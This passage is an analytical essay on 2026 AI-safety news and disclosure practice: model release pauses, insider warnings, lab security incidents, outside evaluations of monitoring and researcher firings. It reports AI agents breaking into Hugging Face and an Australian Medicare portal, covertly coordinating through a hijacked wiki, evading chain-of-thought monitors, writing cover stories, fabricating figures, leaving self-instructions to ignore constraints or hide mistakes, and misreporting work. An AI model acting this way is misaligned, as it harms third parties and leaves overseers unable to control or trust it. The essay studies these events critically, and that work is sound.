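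On 28 September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. This time the report quoted a named official. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorized scope and communicating its actions. In tests it had sometimes continued without asking permission, and had failed to report accurately what it had done. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day.

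The model had also improved at finishing difficult tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that Jain found it hard to balance an agent's ability to push through obstacles with its respect for limits.

The evidence behind Free Press Journal's alarming headline, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, is that the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations. The article does not identify the evaluations or give failure rates or numbers of runs. "Deceptive" could describe an assistant that claims to have checked a whole spreadsheet after checking half of it, or one that conceals a plan from its users. OpenAI's own phrase, quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), was "how it communicates back to the user", which is perhaps too gentle. Jain confirmed that the model had got worse in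 these respects, but not by how much.

Some readers may also have confused GPT-6.1 with another OpenAI model that reached a public chatbot on 20 September during training. Mint describes both cases in one article but includes OpenAI's statement that they involved different models.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after the Journal's report. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception". According to the card's summary, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". That sounds related to the problem that had stopped GPT-6.1. Without GPT-6.1's scores, readers of the September reports can't tell how much of that problem OpenAI fixed in those seven weeks.

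### What Axios reported in November

A week after that release, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. She cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Some people wanted to reserve future models for internal use, and others wanted the companies to stop training new ones.

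The headline on the Axios page called the models "too powerful to ever release". "Ever" overstates the article, in which some insiders thought the problem could be fixed. "Many" is vague. Twenty-five people would be half of one percent of a company with 5,000 employees, and Mills didn't claim that all her sources were employees. The sources may have described their colleagues' opinions accurately, but nobody had taken a survey.

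Two dozen sources are strong evidence that the debate is taking place but weaker evidence about the models, because twenty people who heard about the same test in one meeting count as only one observation of it.

Daily Sabah and Raw Story both relied on Axios, so neither independently confirms its reporting. Daily Sabah's short account kept the disagreement between insiders. Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified new models 'too dangerous'* (2026) described doubts about safe release as secret terror.

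### Checking the claims one at a time

A story like this is easier to judge one claim at a time, since some claims may be true and others false. Readers can check each claim against documents the developer published, preferably before the story appeared, so that they couldn't have been a response to it. The documents should cover the same model or at least a close relative, and the test conditions matter as they do for any other evaluation. A spokesperson's reply confirms only the claims it addresses. The credibility of the remaining claims depends on the sources and whether they were in a position to know.

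| Claim | Published evidence | What the companies told Axios | What rests on the sources alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models are far more capable than released ones | OpenAI's measurements, and mathematical results from both companies | No direct confirmation | How large the gap is |
| They are difficult or impossible to control in tests | Accounts of particular incidents | Safety work could slow releases | "Impossible", and how often control fails |
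| They hide their reasoning | OpenAI's tests of models it has released | No direct confirmation | False explanations from the most advanced internal models |
| Executives will put profits before safety | Several costly delays, which count against it | Both companies may slow down | The prediction itself |

Two days before the Axios story, Pachocki (2026) published figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that bear on the capability claim. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that came next, so lower is better. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits, Warns Of Major Breakthroughs* gives GPT-4's score as about 0.91, which corresponds to a typical probability of 40%. A score of 0.7 would correspond to about 50%. Pachocki links new abilities to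 improvements within this small range. He wrote that OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics after an upgrade to a model that scored about 0.76. He expects further abilities between 0.68 and 0.7, but doesn't know what they will be.

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi sees a huge leap in OpenAI's perplexity graph from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2, and a further gap to the next internal model. OpenAI has therefore documented that it has a model stronger than its best product, at least on this measure. It is harder to say whether that model is "far more powerful", because perplexity covers only the first stage of training. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite nearly three years of progress between them.

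Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that comparing Anthropic's perplexity scores directly is misleading, because its models divide text into more pieces per word, which lowers their perplexity. The evidence about Anthropic comes instead from what its models have done. According to Mills, one of the company's mathematicians presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem more than 150 years old, with help from a version of Claude that Anthropic had not released. On 5 December, both companies announced that they had found the weaknesses in cryptography while testing unreleased models. Of the four claims, this one has gained the most support since Axios published it.

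The claim that such models are difficult or impossible to control is partly documented. An unreleased OpenAI model took part in the Hugging Face break-in, which supports "difficult", but no similar evidence supports "impossible". Bloomberg reports that OpenAI resumed training its most capable systems only after cutting off their internet access, which suggests that its managers thought strict isolation would contain them.

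OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehavior as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This result can't refute the sources' complaints about unreleased models, because OpenAI decided it could release Astra, and the models that do badly on such tests are the ones that stay unreleased.

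The published record is closer to the anonymous accounts on hidden reasoning. Developers monitor a model partly by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts or answers. OpenAI acknowledged in the overview that this had become less reliable with Astra, which could sometimes evade the company's monitors, but said the finding came largely from tests in which staff had told the model to try. Pachocki and 14 co-authors then concluded in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that models will become harder to monitor this way as they grow more intelligent, though the study used indirect and imperfect measures.

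Mills's sources went further, saying that the most advanced internal models had hidden their reasoning entirely or written a deceptive "cover story" to satisfy human monitors. OpenAI's published tests mostly show what a model can do when told to evade monitoring. There is little public evidence that models do this without being told to, which would be much more worrying.

The fall in flags for Astra may be partly due to monitors catching less misbehavior, if the model is better at hiding it. thezvi expects evaluations to become more misleading over time for reasons like this, and treats similar scores from a newer model as a sign that things have gotten worse.

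No document can settle the fear that executives will choose profits over safety, because it is a prediction. Their record is mixed. OpenAI gave up the October launch of GPT-6.1 and said in August that a significant number of Astra workloads would remain paused until they met new security requirements. Anthropic told Axios that it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to improve security. Such delays cost money, but OpenAI also released GPT-6.2 Astra while raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, even though the model was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring in some tests.

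IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that the Axios story didn't include a response from executives to this particular allegation. Outsiders see only the delays that executives accepted, while employees may know of others that executives refused. That is a good reason to take the employees' worry seriously, but Mills didn't report an example.

### The replies and the reactions

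OpenAI's spokesperson told Axios that the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even to its own detriment. Neither disputed the main claims in the replies Axios quoted. Anthropic's remark is also a good answer to people who would keep the best models in-house, since an internal model can still attack outside systems during a test and a thief can still steal it.

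Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wrote that his party must prioritize oversight of the labs and that Americans deserved to hear directly from the employees. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, called waiting until next year "absolutely indefensible" given that the alarm was "nearly universal", though Axios had reported nothing close to universal alarm. Casar's request was more useful because members of Congress could ask a named witness which model had misbehaved, in how many runs and under what instructions. Employees would need protection to answer. No committee appears to have held a hearing with them by early December.

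Skeptics saw the story as another scare and suspected that such stories help the leading companies shut out competitors. The website Freedom Bunker introduced it with "AI FUD is back" (FUD stands for fear, uncertainty and doubt). It noted that the warnings came days after Anthropic's record share sale and while both companies were urging rivals to accept shared limits. It also recalled the investor David Sacks's accusation that Anthropic's "safetyist" allies wanted the government to control all models and chips.

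Hype from executives is not a good explanation for this story, although companies that are already ahead do have a motive for it, since shared limits could protect them. Mills's sources accused their executives of losing touch with the risks, and some wanted to stop the training on which both businesses depend. The story also came too late to help sell Anthropic's shares, because the company had already sold them. None of this means the sources were right about the models.

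### Anthropic's share price that day

On the day of the Axios story, Anthropic's shares fell below their $83 IPO price. Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) relays a midday low of $76, nearly 12% below Monday's close. Axios published at 10:45 UTC, and Reuters' *Anthropic breaks below US$83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026) appeared about an hour and a half later, but the timing alone doesn't show that the warning caused the fall.

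But the shares had been sliding since their first day. They had peaked at $115 and closed on Monday at about $86, so roughly three-quarters of the fall from the peak to Tuesday's low came before the story was published. The previous Friday, the shares had dropped more than 6% in early trading, according to *Anthropic shares slide as AI selloff tests record IPO debut* (Randall, 2026).

Investors had other reasons to sell on Tuesday. The Reuters article carried by CNA, *Anthropic breaks below $83 IPO price as debut rally unravels*, mentions a broad selloff in technology shares, worries about AI valuations and rising interest rates. A filing late on Monday also showed that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had sold more than $280 million of his shares. The article doesn't mention the Axios story.

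Moadel (2026), in *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target*, reports that shares of CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out computing power for AI, fell 8% that morning. This points to a wider cause, but doesn't rule out the Axios story, because a warning that could slow the whole AI boom might hurt those companies too. With so many other causes at work, the day's price can't show whether the story added to Anthropic's fall, let alone whether investors believed the sources.

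## When OpenAI and others disclosed what their models had done in 2026

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google acknowledged incidents involving their models, sometimes within days and sometimes only after outsiders had found out. The incidents are a rough test of how much the timing of disclosure matters. OpenAI admitted its role in the most damaging incident a day after discovering that role, while two fairly minor incidents drew some of the angriest reactions.

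| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the victim learned | When the public learned, and from whom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model posts benchmark results on GitHub | By about 11 May | Soon afterward | No obvious victim | 20 July, from OpenAI |
| OpenAI agents take over a German wiki | Spring | Some weeks before September | Its host had not heard from OpenAI by September | 4 September, from outside researchers and Reuters |
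| OpenAI agent breaks into Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | 11 or 12 August | 10 September, from OpenAI | 24 September, from the prime minister |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | By 16 July, from its own monitoring; 20 July, from OpenAI, whose agents they were | 16 July, from Hugging Face; 21 July, from OpenAI |
| Anthropic models breach three organizations | Before the company's July review | During that review | — | 30 July, from Anthropic |
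| Google's incident | May | — | — | September, from the press, before Google confirmed it |

### Hugging Face and the early admission

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. On 16 July it wrote in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that AI agents had carried out the attack from start to finish, but it didn't know which model they ran on. The public still didn't know four days later, when Axios published *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026).

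OpenAI didn't know at first that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. According to its technical report, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as an ordinary customer to ask whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data. Two days later, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to their own agents, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, so the companies realized they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced its role the next day.

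Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that other AI executives were demanding more details, and that OpenAI's president had dodged journalists' questions because the company was still investigating. Fortune (2026) also noted that when Hugging Face published a 23-page account at the end of the month, OpenAI added seven bullet points to its original post.

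The wording of that post probably didn't help. OpenAI (2026) titled it as the two companies partnering "to address security incident during model evaluation", and did not admit until the second sentence of the original text that its own models had driven the attack. It also called one of the models a "pre-release model", which sounds like a product about to go on sale. A week later, OpenAI explained that the model was a research prototype it had never intended to release.

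The July post also left out the missed warnings. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published with the technical report on 26 August, OpenAI acknowledged that in late May an internal team had seen agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to the same hacking evaluation that later led to the break-in, and advised that there was no need to stop it. After an outage in early July, OpenAI repaired the affected system and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

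OpenAI may not have worked all this out by 21 July, but anyone who read only the first announcement would have concluded that its security team had caught the problem promptly. Even after the August report, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) ran under a headline advertising a list of what OpenAI still hadn't disclosed.

Admitting responsibility early therefore won OpenAI some goodwill from its victim and gave it about five weeks to investigate during which no one could claim it was hiding its involvement. People still asked OpenAI to disclose the rest of what had happened.

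### Results that a model posted itself

The day before that admission, OpenAI disclosed a smaller incident in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). An unreleased model had posted its results from a public benchmark to GitHub, despite instructions to share them only inside the company.

The benchmark is a contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and OpenAI's model had found a better way to do part of it. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already read it. Six successive record-breaking entries credited the method. One came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest.

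Research know-how leaked here without any human choosing to leak it. As with other know-how, taking down the original was useless once people had understood it. OpenAI lost little, because the contest involves tiny models and anyone can enter, but it had wanted to keep the results internal, and a competitor's model built on them.

Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried* calculates that OpenAI disclosed the model's misbehavior at least ten weeks after it happened. In the meantime, the company had celebrated the model for solving a famous mathematical problem without mentioning the misbehavior. The reaction was still mild. The commentator thezvi rejected alarmism but wrote that "the correct amount of alarm is not zero". An OpenAI employee quoted by Transformer thought it was a good sign that the company had withdrawn a popular internal tool for more testing.

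Being open about a problem is easier after fixing it, particularly when no outsider has been harmed. The Hugging Face news also broke the next day, which left little time for people to get angry about the post on GitHub.

### The wiki incident, which outsiders exposed

On 4 September a group of researchers called the Nightingale Collective published a report about DseWiki, a German wiki for programmers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the site had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers reconstructed deleted pages from the wiki's edit history and found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents, which had been using it to exchange messages.

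A Reuters report quoted by Willison said that OpenAI officials had learned of this weeks earlier and kept it quiet while executives dealt with the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode. Outlook Business' *OpenAI agents allegedly hijacked a German programming wiki in May* reports that the company denied one of the allegations, that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation.

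The damage was slight compared with that from the break-in at Hugging Face. Helmut Leitner, who provides hosting for the wiki, told Reuters that its operator had spent hours cleaning up and that OpenAI had not been in touch. A phone call or an email in August would have taken the company almost no effort, and would have given it an answer to the most damaging question, why it had told nobody.

Fortune (2026) reports that Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, wondered whether OpenAI had deliberately stonewalled Congress. After the Hugging Face admission, people had mostly waited for OpenAI's own report. This time, other researchers began searching the web for traces of the agents and soon found more affected sites, so OpenAI no longer controlled when the next incident would become public.

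Some readers also got the wrong idea of how long OpenAI had kept quiet. The OECD, an intergovernmental organization, runs a database of AI incidents with summaries labeled "AI generated". OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) puts the start of the wiki incident in May 2023. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026), a second entry listed under the same date, puts the incident in spring 2024. Anyone who relied on the first entry would think the agents had been loose for more than three years before the public heard about them. Fortune (2026) made a smaller mistake of the same kind, placing the July attack on Hugging Face in August.

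### Medicare and the late email

The Medicare incident began during an internal test, when OpenAI asked an agent to research medical spending. Australia's Medicare statistics portal refused it some information, and the agent got around the restrictions. It read public and non-public files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

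Some news reports gave the delay as 84 days, but it was about 83, because they counted from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* reports that OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August, in the review that followed the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI therefore took seven or eight weeks to discover what its agent had done, and then another month to tell Australia.

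OpenAI emailed a notice about a "security vulnerability" at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September to an inbox where members of the public can report security flaws, according to papers released to the Australian parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges these papers into a timeline. Staff checked the inbox once a day and didn't see the message for almost 36 hours. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived.

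The public learned from Prime Minister Anthony Albanese that an OpenAI agent had hacked Medicare, as SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) reported on 24 September, Australian time. Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to give notice and that the way it did so was also unacceptable. His government set up a taskforce, began a forensic investigation and considered whether anyone had committed a crime. OpenAI explained the month between discovery and notice by saying it had been "validating and investigating the facts", ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports.

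The government also spent two weeks checking facts before it told the public, though it used some of that time to confirm the flaw and start repairing it. It couldn't have begun this work before OpenAI emailed it.

On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, flew to Sydney to answer questions from a parliamentary committee. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* notes that Sam Altman had declined to appear. Kwon began by apologizing, and admitted that the response "was not good enough". He said OpenAI had waited to speak to the affected organizations because it wanted to understand more first. It had since learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

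The committee also asked why nobody had called a minister. Kwon replied that staff had thought of the breach as a technical matter and had looked for technical people to tell, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. This explanation is believable, since a security engineer who finds a flaw in a website normally reports it to the address set aside for flaws. But an engineer who has already broken into the website, even by accident, should do more to inform its owner than send a report to that address.

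Kwon offered some evidence that OpenAI had changed. The week before, it had told New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. It had also informed more than 100 organizations worldwide of incidents involving its agents, and it said it would welcome a legal duty to report them. Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the Medicare breach without OpenAI's email. If so, the company got into trouble for reporting late, when it could have avoided trouble by not reporting at all, which is a good argument against leaving such reports voluntary.

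### Does it help to reveal bad news first?

The reactions seem to favor early disclosure, though other differences between the cases may also explain them. The victim of OpenAI's worst incident praised the company, while incidents involving a statistics portal and a nearly abandoned wiki led to accusations of concealment. But Hugging Face earns its money from AI and had an interest in working with OpenAI, whereas Albanese had to answer to voters about a health system they care about. The later disclosures also came after people had begun to wonder what else OpenAI hadn't told them.

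Experiments can separate timing from these other differences. Psychologists call it "stealing thunder" when people reveal something bad about themselves before an opponent does. Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle tested this on mock jurors in *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials* (1993). In their first experiment, 257 students read or heard one of three versions of a criminal trial. One version left out a damaging fact about the defendant. In another, the prosecutor revealed it, and in the third, the defense lawyer mentioned it before the prosecutor did. A second experiment, with 148 students, used a civil case. In both experiments, the damaging fact hurt a side's case less when that side brought it up first, apparently because the jurors then found that side more credible.

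In *Stealing Thunder*, Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen (2005) tested the same idea on an organization in a crisis. Participants found the organization more credible when it broke the news itself than when someone else did, and those who found it more credible also thought the crisis was less severe.

These results fit the Hugging Face and wiki incidents, but the experiments tested who spoke first, not how long they had waited. In the Medicare case, OpenAI told the victim before anyone else had found the breach, but Australia was furious. The mock jurors also heard the damaging fact all at once and gave their verdict soon afterward, whereas people who followed the Hugging Face story got it in installments over five weeks and learned of the missed warnings near the end.

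The benefit also depends on whether people notice the tactic. Dolnik, Case and Williams found in *Stealing Thunder as a Courtroom Tactic Revisited* (2003) that it stopped working when the opposing lawyer pointed it out to jurors. AI companies have many critics who are ready to do the same. Altman did so when he called Anthropic's warnings about Mythos fear-based marketing.

Apart from OpenAI, Anthropic came closest to disclosing voluntarily. It searched its own records, found three breaches and published the results on 30 July, without being forced to. But OpenAI had admitted to a bigger breach nine days earlier, which made Anthropic's admission much easier, and people were already asking whether other developers had similar problems. Google did not confirm its May incident until September, after the press had reported it.

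### Reasons to wait

OpenAI's reasons for waiting had some merit. Early findings in an investigation are often wrong or misleading, like the "pre-release model" in OpenAI's July post. Developers that report every suspicion will raise many false alarms. Anthropic's August scan flagged millions of transcripts but led to only four confirmed serious incidents. OpenAI was searching about 50 petabytes of data at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, so it probably had many suspicions to check.

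Publishing too soon can also help attackers. OpenAI's agents had escaped through previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, a program that many companies use. Describing those flaws before Artifactory's maker had fixed them would have put those companies at risk. Victims may also want time to prepare. The Australian papers show that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the Medicare breach before they were ready.

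But these are mostly reasons to keep details from the public, and they don't justify withholding them from the victim. Only Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, could fix the flaw, which stayed open to anyone else who found it while OpenAI spent a month checking its facts. The victim can also help with the checking. Hugging Face and OpenAI together worked out in less than a day what neither had worked out alone.

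False alarms are a difficulty, but a developer could notify an organization once a person has confirmed that a model got into its system, rather than for every flagged transcript. It could send the notice even if nobody yet knows how the model got in or what it took. By that standard, Australia should have received a notice in mid-August.

The public can be told a little after the victim, but should be told before the investigation is complete. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI told the victim on the day it made the connection, told the public the next day, and published the technical details 36 days after that. That order protects the investigation and the repairs reasonably well. A victim's wishes should count too, but only for a limited time, since a government or company may want to hide a breach because it is embarrassing.

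### OpenAI's misalignment reports

After the wiki incident, OpenAI said it was "past time" to set standards for sharing such cases, as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*. On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for what it calls misalignment reports, along with the first six, all from training or testing over the previous six months.

Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* describes an agent that had to list large lakes and cite a web page as its source. The agent found the right answer but had no page to cite, so it uploaded its answer to the internet and cited that. Another model, answering questions about earnings in a California county, used an access key that someone had left exposed online. It still couldn't find the figures, so it made them up.

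Two of the reports were about summaries that models write for themselves during long tasks. Anews reports that one model added instructions for later versions of itself to disregard their normal constraints, while others added instructions to conceal mistakes. In the remaining two cases, agents passed messages through an internal software repository and shared files through public hosting sites.

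Individual descriptions like these are far more informative than a total, because a reader can tell that the lake incident was a silly way to satisfy a badly designed task and that the hidden instructions were more worrying. But six examples give little indication of how common such behavior is. OpenAI called them an initial set, and ten days later Axios reported that investigators at OpenAI and elsewhere were looking at tens of thousands of incidents.

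The Medicare breach was not among the six, although OpenAI had known about it for more than a month. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* suggests that the omission was intentional. OpenAI puts incidents that affect another organization on what it calls its "Slow Track", and the first six came from faster tracks. It can therefore disclose a model's lie about earnings figures sooner than a break-in at a government agency, though it says it intends to publish an initial notice of the slower cases as soon as possible.

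The slower track spared Australia an unpleasant surprise in this instance, though the scheme can seem backward because outsiders have more reason to care about the break-in. On 16 September the agency had only just confirmed the flaw, and the prime minister's office did not hear about it until three days later. If OpenAI had emailed in August, both would have had a month to prepare, and the breach could have been the seventh report.

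## What outside evaluators and employees may disclose

On 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, two outside researchers began testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its models. One came from METR and the other from Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits. They finished on 11 August, but the public didn't hear about the review until 22 October. By then OpenAI had fired three of its safety researchers in a dispute over their dealings with outsiders.

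### The review of OpenAI's monitoring system

According to the Reuters report carried by CNA, OpenAI gave the two researchers access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. On site, the researchers were accompanied by employees and worked on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. They wrote a 61-page report for the company but agreed to publish only a broad summary, and they gave OpenAI the right to redact sensitive information before publication.

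The researchers found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitoring system. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected the safeguards on its working systems, but they had not checked this. The researchers tested the system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was expanding it during the review, so the current version may have different problems.

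Reuters gives no failure rates or numbers of attempts. According to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*, the researchers said they did not intend the pilot to provide full public transparency. The pilot worked well for finding flaws, since two people discovered several in three weeks, but it did much less to inform the public.

### What redaction protects and what it hides

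The full report could help an attacker who had already got into OpenAI's systems and wanted to use its agents without setting off alarms. It could also help the agents. Developers train models on text from the internet, and many agents can search it, so a published method of evading a monitor might reach the models it is supposed to watch. Fixing the flaw reduces this danger at OpenAI, but another developer may have the same flaw.

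A rival would learn how OpenAI builds its monitoring and something about its internal systems. Reuters had reported earlier in October that AI companies feared evaluators' staff could take proprietary information to competitors. That concern is a good reason to protect model designs and training methods, but a weaker reason to protect monitoring methods, because the public would benefit if other developers copied a good monitor.

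Redaction can also mislead the public, even when the company has a good reason for it. Suppose testers make 100 attempts to get past a monitor, it catches 90, and the ten that succeed all use the same trick. A model that discovered the trick might escape notice every time, but if the summary gives the 90% figure and leaves out the trick, readers will think a misbehaving model has a one-in-ten chance. The testers could avoid this by writing that one method, which they are withholding, accounted for every failure, since this would tell a criminal very little.

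The researchers had limited freedom to add such a sentence to their summary. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, they could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article carried by Hindustan Times, reports that METR said OpenAI redacted some of the findings.

METR's earlier arrangements were more open. After it evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, Sato, a METR staff member, listed the redactions in an online comment: details of a checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He said none of them had affected METR's conclusions or tone. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that it left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. According to METR, the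 companies could decide which non-public evidence appeared but had no editorial control.

In June, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's entire post about GPT-5.6 Sol. That power is broader than a right to remove secrets, and communications staff have an interest in protecting the company's reputation. Even so, the approved post reported that METR had detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software (METR, 2026). A right of approval therefore doesn't always keep bad news out, though readers can't know what a company would have refused to approve.

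On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes terms that are better than those of the summer review in at least one respect. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

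Other terms are restrictive. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees, such as that a team skipped a safety test, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can, however, report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models, which outsiders have no other way to check.

In September, Sam Altman promised evaluators the same kind of access as employees. thezvi argues that the November agreements fall well short of this, because they are brief pilots that give assessors no access to Slack and limit whom they can talk to. None of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

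Anthropic announced a broader arrangement in October, which includes office space and internal tools for METR's staff. The company told employees to share information with METR's staff except in certain categories, such as model designs. Those categories may include something important, but employees know roughly what they may share. OpenAI and three of its former researchers disagree about whether the researchers shared more than they were allowed to.

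### Employees who talked to outsiders

OpenAI's disputes with departing staff go back at least to 2024, when the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) report in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that he risked losing nearly $2 million in company equity he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after the press covered the agreements.

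In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help much, because they mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, and many of the risks the signatories feared were not illegal.

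The signatories asked companies for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies not to punish staff who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

Two months before the letter, OpenAI had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had warned its board about weak security. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* relays a report that the company fired him and a colleague, Pavel Izmailov, for alleged leaking after an internal investigation. It was not clear what they had allegedly leaked. In a June interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Aschenbrenner said his "leak" was a brainstorming document about safety and security that he shared with three outside researchers for feedback after removing anything sensitive. Outsiders can't judge whether the document contained a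 secret without seeing it.

A similar argument broke out in autumn 2026, when OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that two of them had worked on investigating the Hugging Face break-in and that Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood.

The dismissals followed an investigation into a news leak. On 1 September, The Information had reported that GPT-6 Astra used a new technique that made the model more powerful but its reasoning less visible. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI's security staff suspected Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood, of being the source, and asked to see the three researchers' messages with him. Some of the three had set their messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to disappear. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information, and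 all three researchers deny sharing any outside the company.

OpenAI said the researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its research leaders cited "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the three had described in their open letter, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. In a statement to NPR, whose report KJZZ carried, the company said the violations were repeated and went beyond the work with METR.

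The researchers say they never received a written explanation. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak was told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, which he said was his job. Wang was told that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked OpenAI to remove that access nearly a year earlier, and that she immediately reported opening a sensitive message by mistake.

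Neither side has published enough evidence to settle the matter. OpenAI has not identified the information it says the researchers mishandled, and the disappearing messages might have supported either account. Korbak defended the use of disappearing messages as a basic security practice, which is plausible, but it also makes it harder to prove that a conversation was harmless.

The effect on other employees doesn't depend on who is right. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. That is his account, but at least some have probably become more careful after seeing METR's main technical contact lose his job. Employees can often tell evaluators which records to ask for, so their caution could make the next outside review less informative even if evaluators' formal access is unchanged. A written list of what staff may discuss with evaluators,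 like Anthropic's, would help honest employees and make deliberate leaks easier to identify.

### Must a developer report stolen weights?

California's and New York's AI safety laws do not require a developer to report losing the weights of its best model if no serious harm follows.

| Law | Must a developer report stolen weights? | To whom, and how fast? | Which staff disclosures does it protect? |
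|---|---|---|---|
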